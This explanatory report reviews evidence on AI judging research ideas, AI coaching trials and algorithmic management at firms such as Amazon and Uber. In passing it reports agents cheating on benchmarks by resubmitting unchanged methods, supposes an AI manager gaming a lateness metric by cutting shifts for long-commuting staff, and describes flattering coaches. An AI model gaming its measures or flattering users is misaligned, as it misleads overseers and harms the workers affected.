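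That left 92 pairs, on which they estimated that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close enough to 50% that their results could have been due to chance, although those two were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points in either direction, so the ranking of the models means little. A reader who replied to *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. By this reader's estimate, the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and the models wrote little before answering and could not search the web.

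*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, but in the Stanford experiment, experts' opinions of untested ideas only weakly predicted results. When a model disagrees with the experts, the test can't show which of them is wrong. However, models that mostly appear to be guessing are unlikely to have found a better standard.

Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal addressed it. This weakness matters for an AI manager, which would usually choose between several answers to one question, such as how to get staff to work on time. AI reviewers of scientific papers have a similar bias. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), they focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviewers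 do.

Choosing a good research question may be harder for AI than designing a study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### When other people have to carry out the idea

A weak suggestion wastes a minute of the reader's time when it comes from an AI used as a sounding board, but it can take up weeks of other people's work when it comes from an AI manager. The benefit to an employer of having many ideas depends heavily on how well the system can choose between them.

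Suppose that ideas for reducing lateness differ in value, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of £1,000 a year for each shop. The system scores every idea and picks the one with the highest score. Let r be the correlation between its scores and the true values, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgement. On average, its choice will then beat a randomly chosen idea by:

r × (expected highest score among n ideas, in standard deviations) × £1,000

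| Ideas to choose from | Weak judgement (r = 0.2) | Better judgement (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | £370 | £1,120 |
| 200 | £550 | £1,650 |

In this table, having ten times as many ideas adds only £180 when judgement is weak, while better judgement adds £750 with no extra ideas. Language models have made it very cheap to generate more ideas, but an employer usually has more to gain from judging them better.

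The obvious way to improve judgement is to test ideas in one shop, but trials on staff are slow. Running 150 two-week trials one after another would take nearly six years, and each would disrupt somebody's life. A large chain could run many at once, but some consequences would still take months to appear. For example, moving Dana to afternoons might cut recorded lateness within a fortnight but lead her to resign in the spring.

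The measure also has to be hard to cheat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. An AI manager scored on late arrivals could improve its figures by giving fewer shifts to anyone with a long bus journey. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on OpenAI's latest model, Mowshowitz (2026) complains of a related fault: the model solves extremely hard problems and is very good at getting high scores from an AI grader, but struggles to work out what its user wanted.

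The selection of ideas will probably improve. On *TasteVal*, the speed advantage of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the outcomes of past projects to predict which ideas will work. Those outcomes would be a better training signal than expert opinion. Combining several judgements may also help. *Beyond Black Boxes* cites Doshi and colleagues (2025), who found that single AI evaluations of business strategies were erratic but that many of them together were reliable. However, averaging removes only random errors, so it won't help if a model consistently overrates the same kind of proposal.

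The contrary argument is that good choices depend on facts the model doesn't have, however capable it becomes. The success of a shift-trading app in Dana's shop would depend on whether her colleagues get on, who else has children at school and whether the last such scheme ended in an argument. Little of this is written down. Kemp (2024), also cited in *Beyond Black Boxes*, argues that AI gives a firm a lasting advantage only when it is embedded in that firm's own experience and relationships. The Aristotle trial loosely fits this view because the managers who gained were the experienced ones, but their experience may have helped them in other ways.

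These arguments apply to different decisions. Models are likely to get much better at decisions whose results arrive quickly and whose relevant facts are recorded, such as stock levels or the order of tasks in a warehouse. Choices about people rely more on what those people know. An agent can ask them, but Dana has good reason to be careful about what she tells a system that can also give her a warning. No experiment has yet compared the results of choices made by two copies of a model, one with a firm's private knowledge and one without, so nobody knows how much of the gap in selection comes from missing information and how much from poor judgement.

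## Does AI coaching make people better at their work?

Even a good suggestion from an AI coach is useless unless it changes how someone works. Some coaching systems ask questions that help people set and pursue goals. Others review recordings of finished work or suggest what people could say as they work. In Dana's shop, a coach might ask what she wants to achieve this month, review recordings of the complaints she handled last week, or show her a possible reply on the till screen while a customer waits.

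Many coaching trials report results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

### Coaches that ask questions

The most hopeful comparison with human coaches used a chatbot without a language model. *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) reported two ten-month trials with students at a British business school. Each student chose two goals and repeatedly rated their progress and the goals' difficulty. In one trial, half the students had six one-hour sessions with a professional coach. In the other, half could use Coach Vici, a scripted chatbot that asked why a goal mattered, got the student to commit to particular actions and later asked how they were going. Both coached groups finished with an average score of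 41, compared with 38 and 35 for their control groups.

The evidence that the chatbot Vici matched human coaches is weaker than it looks. The human coaching had ended three months before the final survey, while students could still use Vici. The trials also took place two years apart, and only 75 of the 134 students in the Vici group completed every survey, compared with 94 of the 105 who had human coaches. Still, the Vici group did better than its own control group by the seventh survey. Terblanche and colleagues suggest that Vici's rigidity helped because it always asked about progress, which a human coach might forget to do.

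Two of the same researchers later directly compared human coaches with a chatbot and got a different result. *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching* (De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026) randomly assigned 114 managers, nearly all from one international education company, to a human coach, a chatbot or a waiting list. The chatbot combined a script with a language model. After a month, managers with human coaches rated their success on their first goal considerably higher than those on the waiting list did (*d* = 0.63). The chatbot's advantage over the waiting list was small enough to be due to chance (*d* = 0.20).

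Twelve of the 37 managers never used the chatbot, and the average session lasted 18 minutes instead of the planned hour. The chatbot's advantage was still uncertain when de Haan and colleagues excluded people who hadn't taken up their coaching. But they had designed the trial to detect an effect of about 0.7, and with groups this small it would miss an effect of 0.33 about seven times in ten.

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports a larger trial with a newer model, which found an effect of 0.33. The trial randomly assigned 517 British and American workers to three groups, and all of them set three career goals. One group first talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, another answered written questions on the same topics, and the third had no support. Two weeks later,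 among the 323 people who returned and passed the attention checks, the Leon group reported average progress of 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.02 for the group with no support.

People who answered the written questions scored 3.34, slightly but not significantly lower than those who used Leon. Much of the benefit may come from stopping to think about goals, which doesn't require AI. But Leon made people feel more accountable for their progress than the written questions did (*d* = 0.43), and people who felt more accountable tended to report more progress.

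All these results are people's own ratings of their goals, which are weak evidence of whether anyone became better at a job. A trial registered at the University of California, Berkeley, *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, will compare certified coaches with a current AI tool on leadership skills, but it runs until July 2027.

### Coaches that review recorded work

The evidence on actual job performance is better for systems that review recordings. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) analysed a month-long experiment with 265 new employees of a financial services company, who phoned borrowers about overdue payments. Each day, either an AI system or an experienced manager reviewed five of each employee's calls. The employee then got an email with transcripts, highlighted mistakes and suggestions for better wording.

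Employees who got the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more money than those who got a manager's. This was a hard test for the AI because the other group got daily feedback from an expert, and the company limited the AI to the same five calls, although it could have reviewed far more. The AI's emails pointed out about 24 mistakes on average, compared with about 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more suggestions for correcting each one.

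In Luo and Qin's experiment with sales agents, those in the middle of the rankings gained more from an AI coach than those at the top or bottom, according to the Fox School of Business' *The impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) coaches on sales agents*. The American Marketing Association's *Maximizing the Effectiveness of AI Coaches for Sales Agents* warns that such coaches can overload trainees with feedback and lack the empathy to connect with them, which may be why the weakest agents gained less. *Coaching Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports that combining AI and human coaches raised productivity further.

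AI can also run the practice sessions it gives feedback on. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 968 Americans each had three short text conversations with a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a worker who had just lost a job. Among those who received personal feedback from an AI coach between conversations, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0% of those who watched two short videos of a human coach and 2.9% of those who got no feedback.

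The videos lasted only 92 seconds in total, but they worked as well as the AI coach at reducing one common fault, giving unsolicited advice. A language model scored the conversations, but human judges in a follow-up experiment also tended to prefer the ones that showed these changes. Kumar and colleagues measured the improvement within a single session, so a shop that trained Dana this way could not assume she would still handle complaints better a month later.

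### Coaches that suggest what to say

The largest body of evidence concerns systems that help during a conversation. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. An earlier version of the paper put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novice and low-skilled agents at 34%. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined a little.

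Tutor CoPilot does a similar job for people who teach mathematics to children by text chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see three possible replies, then edit one, ask for others or ignore them all. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 783 tutors access to the tool for about seven weeks. Pupils whose tutors had access passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time, compared with 62% for other pupils. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without.

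Those figures measure the effect of giving tutors access to the tool, whether or not they used it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points, which implies that tutors used it in about three sessions in ten (4 ÷ 14). The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. It had no significant effect on pupils' end-of-year test scores, but pupils often changed tutors, so most had little exposure to it.

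*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an assistant diagnosed customers' problems and drafted replies for support agents. Chats got shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but customers were just as likely as those served without the assistant to come back with the same problem within three days. If Alibaba had looked only at speed and ratings, it would have concluded that its staff had become better at solving problems.

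### Why beginners gain most

These assistants mostly pass on what good workers already do. Wang and colleagues built Tutor CoPilot from recordings of experienced teachers explaining their reasoning aloud. Tutors with the tool were more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, as expert teachers do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that the assistant they studied spread the practices of more able workers. Advice at the level of a very good colleague helps most people who are below that level. A worker already at that level has little to learn from the advice and still has to spend time reading it.

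At Alibaba, the assistant lowered ratings for the fifth of agents who had been rated highest before the experiment, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Agents there handle several chats at once. When the top performers used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply, so Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted a routine that had worked well. An employer could avoid this by making the tool optional for its best staff, but only if those workers can tell when it is slowing them down.

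Beginners gain from AI advice, but they don't necessarily gain from every use of AI at work. *AI and jobs* describes a telemarketing experiment by Jia and colleagues (2024) in which a chatbot did the first part of the sales work and filtered out uninterested customers. The chatbot took over easy work that beginners might have learned from, and left the less skilled agents with harder conversations, which took them longer. The skilled agents benefited more.

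Coaching everyone from the same examples could also eventually reduce the supply of new ones. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a warning from Brynjolfsson and colleagues that the best agents followed the AI's recommendations more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. If the best workers come up with fewer answers of their own, there will be fewer new examples for training the next version of the assistant.

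### What remains when the coach is switched off

Workers can perform better with an assistant without learning anything. Software failures at the customer-support company sometimes cut off the assistant's suggestions without warning, which created a natural test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who had used the assistant were still more productive during these failures than they had been before they got it. They also found that agents' English had become more fluent, particularly among those working outside the United States. *Generative AI at Work* therefore offers good evidence that some workers learn, although it doesn't show how long the skills would last if the assistant were permanently removed.

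Laboratory experiments are less encouraging. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading comprehension. People who lost AI help after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because people who asked for help may have been struggling anyway.

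*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), by contrast, found that some of the benefit carried over and that previous AI use did no harm. But participants only answered questions about the task they had just finished, which tests whether they understood that task, not whether they could do another.

Differences in what the AI provides probably explain much of the disagreement. An AI that solves an arithmetic problem leaves the person nothing to practise. A customer-support worker who gets a suggested reply still has to judge whether it fits and then sees how the customer responds, many times a day for months. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence* also cites a finding that help from GPT-4 during mathematics practice harmed high-school students' later unaided work, but that a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

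It is easier to tell whether people have improved when a system comments afterwards, because they do the work alone. The debt collectors made every call without live help, so the extra money they collected reflects what they could do themselves. But the daily emails continued throughout the month, and Tong and colleagues didn't test what happened once the emails stopped.

### When workers know that the feedback comes from AI

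The debt-collection experiment also varied who employees believed had written their feedback. The company told some employees the truth, and told others that a manager had written the AI's feedback or that the AI had written a manager's. The table gives the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency.

| | Told it came from AI | Told it came from a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
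| A manager wrote the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Believing that feedback came from AI lowered employees' collections by about 5%, whether or not AI had written it. In a survey, employees who thought AI had written their feedback trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to machines. They also seem to have learned less from it. Among employees who got the AI's feedback, those who knew its source had stopped making about 14 of their earlier mistakes by the fourth week, compared with 18 for those who thought a manager had written it.

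The company would still have benefited from AI feedback if it had been honest about the source. Employees who knew their feedback came from AI collected about 7% more than those who knew it came from a manager (11,212 compared with 10,489). To get the full gain, the company would have had to keep lying to its staff, who would probably have trusted it even less if they had found out.

Tong and colleagues suggest giving AI feedback to long-serving employees and human feedback to new ones, because telling people that their feedback came from AI had a smaller effect on those who had been at the company longer. But everyone in the experiment was still on probation and had been there for seven months at most, so the results can't show how someone with ten years' service would react.

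People may also have become more used to AI since then, as none of the debt collectors had ever received feedback from an AI system. In a newer experiment, *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (Barger, 2025), participants had a one-hour session with either a human coach or an animated "AI coach" that a human coach was secretly operating. According to a summary of the paper, participants rated their working relationship with either coach about equally. This suggests that the AI label alone need not spoil a coaching session. The two results are compatible, though, because Barger's participants were working on goals they had chosen, while the debt collectors were learning a job that they feared AI might take.

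### Coaches that flatter

Language models tend to agree with users who are wrong, which is a serious fault in a coach. If a worker wrongly blames her lateness entirely on the bus company, a flattering coach will sympathise and help her write a complaint. She may enjoy the conversation but still arrive late as often as before.

None of these trials directly measured how often a coach praised poor work. But people may like a coach that adds little, just as managers in the Aristotle trial could gain confidence without writing better strategies. In Schimpf and colleagues' trial, people were considerably more willing to recommend Leon than the written questionnaire (*d* = 0.52), but Leon improved their progress barely more than the questionnaire did (*d* = 0.08). Two weeks later, the difference in willingness to recommend was no longer significant.

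Developers can design coaching systems to limit flattery. Tutors with Tutor CoPilot used less empty encouragement, such as "That's a good try!", than tutors without it. The debt-collection system compared each call with a library of good practice and found more than twice as many mistakes as the managers did. Both systems could examine the work directly. A coach that only asks questions relies on the person's account of their work, which makes it harder to notice when that account is wrong.

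A coach with access to Dana's clock-in times and the bus company's records could point out that she was also late on days when the bus was on time. But that is the same data her employer would need to monitor her.

### Who can read the coaching record

At the debt-collection company, the managers who reviewed calls could not promote, demote or dismiss anyone. The human resources department made those decisions, and company policy forbade staff from sharing feedback with colleagues. This separation protects workers only as long as the people who decide on dismissals don't read the feedback. A list of 24 mistakes a day is useful to a trainee, but an employer could also use it to justify dismissing them during probation.

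Coaching software can easily end up close to such decisions. Valence, which sells an AI coach called Nadia, followed 11,000 employees of a technology company through a full performance-review cycle to find out whether coaching affected their performance (*Does AI coaching move performance*, 2026). Such a study has to link people's use of the coach to their performance ratings. Researchers can do that without showing the employer individual records, but the same link would let a manager see who had asked for help and how often.

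People may confide more readily in a machine because it can't gossip or be disappointed in them. There is some support for this. Schimpf and colleagues asked for career goals, yet 70 of the 107 people who talked to Leon also set at least one goal outside their careers. However, they were volunteers recruited online, and their employers had no part in the trial. Leon also made people feel more accountable, so they treated it as if its opinion mattered. And four of the managers offered the chatbot in de Haan and colleagues' study asked for a human coach instead.

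If people do tell a machine more than they would tell a human coach, the record contains more that could be used against them, so confidentiality matters more. Collecting less is one safeguard, but it can make the coaching worse. Tutor CoPilot removed names and sent only a short stretch of each conversation to the outside company that ran the language model. In early tests, tutors had preferred the suggestions it produced when it sent more of the conversation.

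Another safeguard is to let workers choose what their managers see. De Haan and colleagues shared managers' coaching goals with their bosses only if the managers agreed. Of the 114 people in the trial, 33 did not agree, although they had all volunteered for coaching and most were fairly senior. Someone on probation would have more reason to refuse but might find it harder.

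## What has algorithmic management done to work so far?

Workers have reason to care who can read their coaching records, because many employers already let software act on data about their staff. Algorithmic management became common before language models did, so there is far more evidence about its effects than about the effects of AI managers.

### How common it is

*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on an OECD survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries. Interviewers phoned the managers, who all worked at firms with at least 20 employees, between June and August 2024. The survey covered 15 tools, of which four instruct workers, seven monitor them and four evaluate them. They include software that allocates schedules, tracks fatigue or penalises poor performance. A firm with any one of the 15 counted as a user of algorithmic management.

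| Share of firms with at least one tool | Any kind | Instructs | Monitors | Evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

American firms also tend to have more of the tools. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers said their firm had ten or more, while European firms mostly had between three and five. The gap is especially large for intrusive tools. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan. Across all six countries, firms were more likely to use software to reward good work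 (23%) than to penalise poor work (14%).

Sixty per cent of managers told the OECD that the tools had improved their decisions, because they had more information, could decide faster and had more freedom to decide. But nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools had noticed at least one problem. They most often said that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), that they couldn't follow the software's logic (27%) or that it didn't adequately protect workers' physical and mental health (27%). American managers, whose firms had the most tools, reported problems most often.

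These answers can't show what the tools did to workers. A manager knows whether a decision felt easier to make, but may not know that someone skipped a break to meet a target. The survey also didn't compare workplaces before and after they adopted the tools. It counted firms, not people, so a company that tracks two van drivers counts the same as one that times everybody's work.

Surveys of workers produce much lower figures. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) that 19% of EU employees surveyed in 2024 said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that one allocated their tasks and 10% that one determined their working hours. The European Commission's *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* draws on phone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27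 member states, which its Joint Research Centre commissioned in 2024 and 2025. It reports that employers digitally monitor the working hours of 37% of workers, and that software automatically allocates shifts to 24% and tasks to 21%.

The two surveys' results differ most on working hours (10% compared with 24%), probably because of the questions' wording. The Commission's interviewers asked workers whether a digital device automatically allocated their shifts. Someone whose manager writes the rota by hand and sends it through an app might well say yes. Eurofound asked whether a computer program determined people's hours, which is a stricter test. Both surveys could also miss software that workers don't know about. Only about half the workers in the Commission's survey said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring.

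The European Commission distinguishes four forms of digital control at work: software that tracks people's location, records what they do on a computer, directs their work and evaluates it. About 2% of EU workers are subject to all four. Surveillance is much more common among people who work remotely through online platforms. In a separate European survey, three-quarters of them reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026).

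### How software directs, rates and pays people

To allocate tasks, software keeps a list of open jobs and available workers, scores possible matches on things such as distance or skill, and sends each job to a worker's phone or scanner. The worker usually can't see why they were given it. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Uber driver as saying that when no trips arrive after two refusals, a driver wonders whether the system is ignoring them and decides to accept the next trip whether it suits them or not. Even if Uber's software doesn't penalise refusals, the suspicion that it might is enough to change what drivers do.

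*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, describes three targets that Amazon uses to set the pace of work in its warehouses: the number of tasks per hour, the time allowed for each task, and a limit on time spent not actively doing one. When workers can't keep up, automated systems start a disciplinary procedure that can end in dismissal. Amazon publicly denies that it sets quotas. Software sets the pace of work for only 5% of EU workers, so Amazon's warehouses are an extreme case.

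Ratings turn customers' opinions, or a count of finished work, into a score that affects what a worker gets next. About 12% of EU workers are automatically ranked against their colleagues, and 4% get work or shifts based on customers' ratings. One bad rating lowers a newcomer's average more than an experienced worker's. Suppose a customer gives one star out of five to a worker whose earlier ratings were all five stars. The average falls to 4.81 if the worker had 20 earlier ratings, but only to 4.98 if they had 200. If the platform penalised anyone below 4.9 by giving them less work, only the newcomer would lose work.

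Variable pay replaces a fixed rate with a price that software calculates for each job. Uber used to charge British passengers by distance and time and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023, it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, according to the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. When Uber took 25%, a driver who knew that the fare was £20 also knew they would get £15. Now they could get £10 or £21 for the same fare, and Uber forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, argues that such systems continually test how little pay workers will accept.

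Software can also stop giving someone work. Platforms do this by closing a worker's account, which they call deactivation. Some drivers have challenged this in court. Ordinary employers can withhold shifts in a similar way. In the Commission's survey, 7% of workers said their shifts could be automatically cancelled or suspended if their performance score fell too low. Workers can then lose income because of an error in the data. The Senate HELP Committee found that Amazon had dismissed injured workers who were on approved medical leave, often because its time-tracking systems had failed.

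### Speed and injuries in warehouses

Robots and software have made warehouse work much faster. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that automation can raise productivity two- to fourfold. It also describes a study in which Brad Greenwood, Gordon Burtch and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon warehouses that use robots with those at traditional ones. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls that keep people off work, but 77% more of the less severe kind, such as sprains and repetitive strain.

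With these percentages, total injuries would fall only if severe injuries had made up more than about 66% of all injuries in the traditional warehouses (0.77 ÷ (0.40 + 0.77)). But an employer that counted only lost working days would see a clear improvement, because the less severe injuries usually lead to lighter duties rather than time off.

Greenwood and his colleagues also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those who worked with robots often described the job as less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times those in other warehouses. At 100 items an hour, a worker makes 1,000 picks in a ten-hour shift. At three times that rate, they make 3,000, or one every 12 seconds. Workers with robots walk and lift less, but at these higher targets they repeat the same movement far more often.

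This comparison can't separate the effect of the robots from the effect of the pace targets. Amazon's internal research, which the Senate committee describes, comes closer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed speed targets and gave people more time off. An internal team called Project Soteria found that both changes had reduced the risk of injury, and asked the company to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused because they worried about productivity and late deliveries. In 2021, another team calculated how many times per shift a person could repeat the movements of one job before the risk of harm increased. Amazon tested how a limit would affect customers, then decided not to introduce one.

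The committee's report is not a neutral source. Bernie Sanders, a prominent critic of Amazon, chaired the committee, and the report relied heavily on workers who had volunteered their stories. Amazon gave the committee only 285 documents in 18 months. It also said that the accurate analysis was a later internal one, which had suggested that workers' own "frailty" explained their injuries. The pandemic changed much else in the warehouses too, so the effects of pausing discipline are hard to separate from those of other changes. Still, Project Soteria's findings deserve more weight than complaints from outsiders, because they came from Amazon's own staff and were inconvenient for the company.

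Injury statistics also suggest that Amazon's warehouses are unusually dangerous. In 2023, they recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average, which includes Amazon itself, by far the industry's largest employer. In each of the seven years the committee examined, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in the rest of the industry. In a survey for the UIC Center for Urban Economic Development's *Pain Points* (2023), 41% of Amazon warehouse workers said they had been injured there and more than half said they felt burned out, Fortune (2023) reported. Without similar answers from workers at other companies, the survey can't show how much of this is due to Amazon's methods.

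Amazon's managers chose the targets and had research that suggested how to make them safer, so what happened there does not mean that software must injure people. The software let managers enforce the targets on every worker throughout every shift, more thoroughly than human supervisors could have.

### Pay and waiting time at Uber

The best evidence on variable pay comes from drivers' own records. British and EU law lets people request the data a company holds about them. Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers make such requests. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024, and compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after.

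The result depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal ruled that drivers are also working while logged in and waiting for a trip.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

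Drivers' hourly pay while on a job barely fell, and most of the loss came from spending more of the day waiting for jobs. Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of logged-in time that drivers were paid for, which dropped from about 60% to about 53%. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so it can have more drivers on the road, and shorter waits for passengers, at little cost to itself. All of these figures are before drivers' spending on fuel, insurance and repairs.

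Binns and colleagues found that Uber's average share per trip was still 25% after the change, which in one sense supports the company's statement that its share of fares remained stable. But Uber took a larger share of expensive trips and a smaller share of cheap ones, sometimes making a loss on them. If it took nothing from a £10 fare and half of a £40 fare, its average share per trip would be 25%, but it would keep £20 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 40%. This helps explain how the amount Uber kept, before its other costs, for each hour that a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024.

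The effects on individual drivers varied widely. For the 114 drivers with records for both years, average hourly pay, counting waiting time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. The two groups had earned similar amounts before dynamic pricing.

Uber rejected the study, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The study does have real weaknesses. The drivers volunteered through an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices, and people unhappy with their pay may be more likely to volunteer. The study had no comparison group of drivers who kept the old system. Drivers also told the researchers that Uber had recently recruited many new drivers, and more competition for trips would lengthen waiting times under any pricing formula. The study is therefore better evidence of what happened to these drivers' pay than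 of why it happened. Uber could settle the question, because it has data on every driver's pay, fares and waiting times.

### Schedules, monitoring and stress

Scheduling software forecasts how many staff an employer will need at each time of day and sets shifts to match. Union Syndicale's *Job Quality and Digitalisation* describes how this can break a continuous working day into short paid periods with unpaid gaps. If Dana works from nine to five in a shop that is quiet after lunch, the software might instead schedule her from nine to twelve and from four to seven. The shop would pay her for two fewer hours, but she would finish two hours later. Like Uber's drivers, she would not be paid for the quiet periods.

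The survey evidence on scheduling is mixed. Eurofound found that employees with automated schedules were more likely to experience job strain, meaning their job's demands exceeded the support and freedom they had to meet them. But among people whose jobs were already strained, those with automated schedules had slightly better well-being, a result that was only marginally significant. A program that sets hours in advance may provide some relief in a chaotic workplace, but the survey can't confirm that.

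Performance monitoring had the most consistent links with poor health. Monitored employees in strained jobs reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than either monitoring or strain alone would predict, though the extra effect was small. An earlier review by Ball (2021), cited in the Commission's report, similarly found that excessive monitoring can increase stress and staff turnover and reduce job satisfaction.

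For the average worker, these links are weak. In the Commission's survey, the correlation between the number of ways an employer monitored a worker and that worker's stress was only 0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the differences in stress between workers. Most of the monitoring was mild, such as a card that records when people enter and leave, so the average can hide serious harm to the few people under constant surveillance. The workers under all four kinds of digital control did report more stress and less autonomy than others.

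Workers' experience also varies with what the software controls. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the same survey and found that workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, found it harder to take breaks and felt more stress. The links were strongest where software set how people did their tasks and how fast. Eurofound found only a weak link between strain and software that allocates tasks. This is compatible with the other finding, because a program that only assigns Dana her next task, such as restocking the shelves, leaves her more freedom than one that also times her and specifies each step.

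None of these surveys can prove that the software caused the stress, because employers may be more likely to install it in jobs that were already fast and stressful, such as warehouse and call-centre work. Differences between countries suggest that the setting matters at least as much as the software. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), another analysis of the Commission's survey, found the negative links almost exclusively in central and eastern Europe, while results in western countries were generally neutral. It attributes the difference to labour market institutions, which could include strong unions and strict rules on dismissal, but countries also differ in their industries and in how much monitoring they do. A Norwegian survey published by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties, linked algorithmic management to heavier workloads, lower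 trust and more stress, but found that these effects depended heavily on workplace conditions.

The European surveys didn't measure output, so they can't show whether monitoring makes people work better. The debt-collection experiment with AI feedback offers some evidence that monitoring can help, but the company used the recordings for training, not for discipline. Much of the effect of monitoring may depend on whether workers expect it to lead to help or punishment.

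### Do workers get the promised benefits?

Supporters of algorithmic management argue that it treats workers more consistently, gives them more control over their hours and leaves less room for favouritism. All three would matter a lot to someone with an erratic or spiteful boss.

Consistency is the most plausible of these benefits. A points system for lateness gives the manager's friend the same points as Dana, and she can check the total. But this consistency depends on the software's rule and its records. Uber's old formula was consistent, and drivers could verify it. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, Binns and colleagues could no longer predict a driver's pay for a trip from earlier, similar trips at similar times. Amazon's dismissals of workers on medical leave show that a program can also apply its rule perfectly to a record that wrongly lists somebody as absent, and it will repeat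 the mistake for everyone with the same faulty record.

Uber drivers have flexible hours in the sense that they can log in when they like and stop without permission. A parent who can work only during school hours may value this more than a higher wage. But a driver who needs to earn £100 by three o'clock has to guess when trips will come and what they will pay, and dynamic pricing has made both harder to predict. Drivers at the researchers' workshop didn't ask for fixed shifts, but one suggested that Uber advise people on which hours to work, so that they could plan around demand. In ordinary jobs, digital control seems to go with less flexibility. The Commission found that workers under all four kinds of digital control had less flexible hours than average.

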